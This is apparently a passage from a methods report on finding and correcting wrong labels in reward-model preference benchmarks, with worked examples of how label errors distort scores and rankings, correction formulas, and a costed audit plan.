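In the invented audit of five-level series, 52 of 100 raters preferred level 3 to level 4, which supports neither an order nor a tie. Each series has ten pairs, and only one compares levels 3 and 4.

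| Repair | Pairs left per series | Makes sense if |
|---|---|---|
| Remove level 4 | 6 | The last edit often fails |
| Merge levels 3 and 4 | 9 | Both are clearly worse than level 2 |
| Score levels 3 and 4 as a tie | 10 | People find them equally good |
| Relabel after review | 9 or 10 | One is clearly better, but not always the same one |
| Keep only nested pairs | 4 or 10 | The order depends on counting errors |
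| Narrow the claim to factual accuracy | 10 | The added statement is false, but raters don't mind it |

Merging levels 3 and 4 is the best choice on this evidence because it drops only the pair in doubt. Removing level 4 would also discard its comparisons with levels 0, 1 and 2. But after merging, six of the nine remaining pairs involve the merged level, so heavily damaged responses count for more. Choosing level 3 or level 4 at random for each prompt avoids this.

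Scoring the levels as a tie requires evidence that they are equal. If the true preference rate is 50%, a study needs about 860 forced choices for an 80% chance of showing that the rate lies between 45% and 55%. Even then, raters could have strong preferences that split evenly between the two levels, in which case a tie would be the wrong label for most pairs.

Relabelling would settle that case if several people judged each pair. Five raters who are only guessing still produce a majority every time, but they all agree on just one pair in 16. Maintainers should therefore drop pairs without a clear verdict. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, discarded pairs if annotators couldn't reach a consensus after discussing them. Agreement rose from 63% before discussion to about 85% after it. The 63% better reflects how clear the differences were, because people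 in a discussion can persuade each other.

If the errors accumulate from level to level, every pair is already nested, so keeping only nested pairs removes nothing. If the script drew fresh errors for each level, only the four comparisons with the original remain. Narrowing the benchmark's claim from quality to factual accuracy keeps every pair, but someone has to confirm that the added statements are false and relabel the score to match.

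Maintainers of other benchmarks have removed far more items than they relabelled. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised samples from 15 older benchmarks, correcting wrong answers and removing questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Across the 14 text benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected 26. Preference pairs can be ambiguous too. When the better response depends on what the user wanted, no new label would be right for everyone.

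Repairs can also upset a benchmark's balance. *RePOPE* (2025), a corrected version of a test of whether models see objects that aren't in an image, warns that its "yes" and "no" answers are no longer equally common, which may bias accuracy. RM-Bench balances styles in a similar way, so a reward model that always prefers the richer style averages 50% across the Easy and Hard comparisons. If maintainers deleted the flagged 15% of Easy and 32% of Hard chat comparisons, that model would score 56% on the rest. Averaging the Easy and Hard scores with equal weight would keep its score at 50%.

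### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a reward model ranks a share a of the pairs correctly, and a share e of the labels are wrong. The model gets a point for a correct ranking if the label is right, and for an incorrect ranking if the label is wrong. If its mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels,

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a true accuracy of 90% and 10% wrong labels, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Solving for a gives the correction:

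a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

Under this assumption, wrong labels shrink the gap between two models but don't reverse it as long as e is below 50%. With 10% wrong labels, a 5-point gap becomes 4 points. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves a related result, that a perfect classifier still has the highest expected score if the label errors depend only on the true class and the right label is always the most likely one.

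The assumption is doubtful for constructed labels. If a rule wrongly favours short answers, reward models that share this preference will agree with its errors far more often than other models will. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong. Model A agrees with 90% of the right labels and 10% of the wrong ones, while model B agrees with 85% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones.

| Scoring method | Model A | Model B |
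|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 81 + 1 = 82% | 76.5 + 8 = 84.5% |
| Corrected labels | 81 + 9 = 90% | 76.5 + 2 = 78.5% |
| Wrongly labelled pairs deleted | 90% | 85% |
| Either ranking accepted on those pairs | 91% | 86.5% |

Model B leads by 2.5 points on the original labels, although its true accuracy is 11.5 points lower. Deleting the ten pairs restores the right order but hides most of the gap, because it removes eight pairs that B ranked incorrectly.

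In general, the worse model comes out ahead if

e × (its lead in agreement with wrong labels) > (1 − e) × (its deficit on right labels)

With 10% wrong labels, the lead has to be more than nine times the deficit. Model B's deficit is 5 points, so it needs a lead of more than 45 points, and its lead is 70. The 40-point lead that Land and Bikel found for Skywork-Reward V2 could offset a deficit of up to 4.4 points.

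### Correcting scores with a checked sample

No single correction works for both models. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which researchers use when an imperfect test measures how common something is, takes two rates. One is the share t of a model's correct rankings that the labels count as correct, and the other is the share f of its incorrect rankings that they count as correct:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − f) / (t − f)

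For model A, t is 0.90 and f is 0.10. For model B, they are about 0.97 and 0.37. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, point out that this correction is sensitive to noise in the two rates when there are few human labels. Their method estimates everything together and keeps the rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. It lowered mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives they tested, and by up to about 30% when they also separated cases by the judge's confidence.

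In the setting that Shen and colleagues study, model judges grade a language model's answers, so each new language model needs new human labels. A reward model benchmark is easier to correct because the right label for a pair is the same for every reward model. People can check one random sample of pairs, and maintainers can use it to correct every reward model's score.

The simplest method is to measure how much a model's score on the sample changes when the human labels replace the original ones, then add this change to its score on the whole benchmark. Model B's score would fall by 6 points on average. With 400 checked pairs, the 95% interval for its corrected score would be about 75.5% to 81.5%, and model A's would be about 87% to 93%. These intervals are enough to show that the published order is wrong, if the people checking the pairs are right.

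### Bounds when only the error rate is known

Sometimes an audit estimates how many labels are wrong without identifying them. Let S be a model's observed score, and let x be the share of all pairs on which it agrees with a wrong label. These are undeserved points. On the remaining wrong labels, a share e − x of all pairs, the model loses points that it deserves. So

true accuracy = S − x + (e − x) = S + e − 2x

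Because x is between 0 and e, true accuracy is between S − e and S + e. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the range is 72% to 92% for model A and 74.5% to 94.5% for model B, so the error rate alone isn't enough to tell which model is better.

The upper bound is tighter for very high scores. A model that scores 95% disagrees with only 5% of the labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the model must agree with at least half of the wrong ones, so its true accuracy is at most 95%. A model that scores 100% has a true accuracy of exactly 90%. In general, true accuracy can't exceed 2 − S − e, where S is the score and e is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

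Comparisons between two models depend only on the pairs they rank differently. If model B leads model A by 2.5 percentage points on a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, its lead is 25 pairs. Correcting a label that only B agreed with lowers B's score by one pair and raises A's by one, so 13 such corrections would put A ahead. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows this fragility on Chatbot Arena, where removing two human votes was enough to change which model ranked first. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

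Reviewers who want to know which of two models is better should therefore start with the pairs on which the models differ. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) extends this idea with ATLAS, a method that predicts which labels need correcting and sends experts the ones that most affect the final score. Its guarantees hold no matter when the auditor stops, and it typically needed far fewer reviews than competing methods with the same guarantee.

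### Rankings before and after correction

Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before Vendrow and colleagues revised it, and the second-highest afterward. However, the top models' scores were so close that small changes could move a model several places. In Vendrow and colleagues' table for 274 cleaned GSM8K questions, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each made one error, and five other models made two. On the original sample of 300 questions, the 24 models had averaged about ten errors each, and nearly half of these were caused by faults in the benchmark.

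Correcting labels can change larger gaps too. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, studied two benchmarks for programs that turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one and 62.8% in the other. They corrected a random sample of 100 examples from the larger set behind the first benchmark and rescored 16 systems. One system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first, and others moved by up to nine places. The rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was only 0.32. In *RePOPE*, some of the models with the best F1 scores, which penalize both missed objects and false alarms, fell to the bottom of the ranking.

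In other cases, corrections hardly mattered:

- Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, rescored 103 image classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, where 32% of images had no correct label. Top-ten models moved by at most two places.
- *KnowVis* (2026) corrected a model judge's errors in an audit of five image generators, and none moved by more than one place.
- *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for model judges, removes the pairs in which wrong labels are most common. Leaving them in gives almost the same ranking (a correlation of at least 0.997) and the same top ten, probably because automatic checks had already caught most errors.

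Nobody appears to have published a similar re-ranking of reward models. RankJudge is the closest comparison and suggests that the ranking would change little, but its labels had already passed checks that RM-Bench's rewritten responses didn't have. The error rate alone is also a poor predictor of how much a ranking changes, as ImageNet-Hard shows. The change depends on whether models differ in how often they agree with the wrong labels, and the results for Skywork-Reward V2 suggest that at least one reward model differs a lot from its peers.

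The scoring method can affect scores more than correcting the labels does. When Guo accepted both the original and corrected labels, the best classifier gained 8 points, but it gained only 1 point when just the corrected labels counted, because it lost credit for answers that had matched a wrong label. Maintainers of a reward model benchmark should report a strict score, in which only the reviewed label counts, alongside any score that also accepts the original label.

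### Deleting what a panel of models dislikes

Deleting every pair whose label most models reject, without review, would make the benchmark's contents depend on the judgments of reward models, which it is meant to test. People who prepare training data do something similar, but developers can test whether it improves training. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), for example, compares methods for cleaning preference data, one of which has six top reward models from RewardBench vote on each label.

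Suppose 900 pairs have correct labels, and the models on the panel share a bias that makes them fail 50 of these. A panel model gets 765 of the other 850 right. A new model without the bias gets the same 765 right, plus the 50. The panel model scores 85% and the new model scores 91%. If maintainers delete the 50 pairs, both models score 90%, which hides the new model's advantage.

Unanimous rejection doesn't prove that a label is wrong either. Guo looked at ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. People had found that 61% of these images had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of the whole set, so unanimous misses were a good sign of labelling errors. But deleting all of these images would also have removed the 39% with correct labels, including some of the hardest valid ones. Guo instead took 5,735 images that at least 50 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that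 two separate rounds of human labelling had confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Classifiers not used in the selection scored 22% on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, so the set was still hard after the bad labels were removed.

### Reviewing flagged and unflagged pairs

People should decide what to change, using blind comparisons. Jin and colleagues had two people assess each example that an AI agent had flagged, and all four team members discussed disagreements. The team rejected 17% of the agent's flags on one benchmark and 11% on the other. This check was useful but not blind, because the team was verifying the agent's stated reasons.

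Reviewers also need to check a random sample of unflagged pairs. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that at least one model got wrong, so they describe their error counts as a lower bound. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, had people check 50 pairs it retained because three model judges agreed and 50 it discarded because they split. Where people reached a consensus, it matched the models' label on 77.4% of the retained pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. The filter helped, but more than a fifth of these retained labels still conflicted with the human consensus.

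For example, suppose a search flags 200 of 3,000 pairs, and reviewers find that 160 of these labels are wrong. They also check 300 of the 2,800 unflagged pairs and find six wrong labels, or 2%. That suggests 56 wrong labels among the unflagged pairs, with a 95% interval of about 26 to 120. The benchmark's error rate is then about 7%, with an interval of 6% to 9%. Without the check of unflagged pairs, the maintainers would have reported 5%.

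Maintainers can check whether the repairs favour the models that flagged pairs by also scoring a held-out panel of models that took no part in the flagging. If deletions raise the flagging models' scores by 5 points and those of equally strong held-out models by only 1, the maintainers should look at the deleted pairs again. The held-out models should come from other developers, though even those may share the flagging models' bias.

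### An audit in order

The budgets below cover one kind of alteration and assume three minutes per judgment. Step 3 includes enough choices to detect a 60% preference, but not a much smaller one.

| Step | Budget | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the rule and the claim, and list the errors in a few finished series | 8 hours | The script or prompts, and the exact claim |
| 2. Check 100 altered responses for the intended errors | 5 hours | The share of edits that failed |
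| 3. Collect 200 blind choices for each of the four adjacent steps | 40 hours | Counts and intervals for every step |
| 4. Have 250 judges compare each altered level with the original in two series | 100 hours | Scaling coefficients, how errors were counted, and any reversals between groups |
| 5. Search the results of 60 to 80 models for suspicious labels | Computing only | The full flagged list and the models used |
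| 6. Have two blind reviewers judge 200 flagged and 300 random unflagged pairs | 50 hours | Verdicts, agreement before discussion, and the estimated error rate |
| 7. Repair the benchmark and rescore all models, including the held-out panel | Computing only | Scores and ranks with the original labels, with corrected labels, and without doubtful pairs |

The total is about 200 hours, half of it for the scaling tests in step 4. An auditor with less money should cut those tests first if the errors are nested, since judges are then less likely to disagree about the order. The auditor should keep the random sample in step 6, because no other step shows how many wrong labels the search missed.

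If models supplied some of the labels, maintainers can also publish how many labels change when other models do the labeling. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had three more models annotate its 2,400 responses and rebuilt the preference pairs from their answers. The preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and switched in 1.2%. This shows that the labels don't depend much on one model, though all four models could make the same mistake.

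*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) suggests keeping some corrected labels secret. A developer who has tuned a model to the public benchmark won't know which labels the maintainers have corrected, so the model may keep agreeing with the old mistakes. The maintainers can publish the size of the secret set and each model's score on it. Truong and colleagues recommend adding new models to the panel every quarter, which would also give maintainers a regular date for repeating the search.
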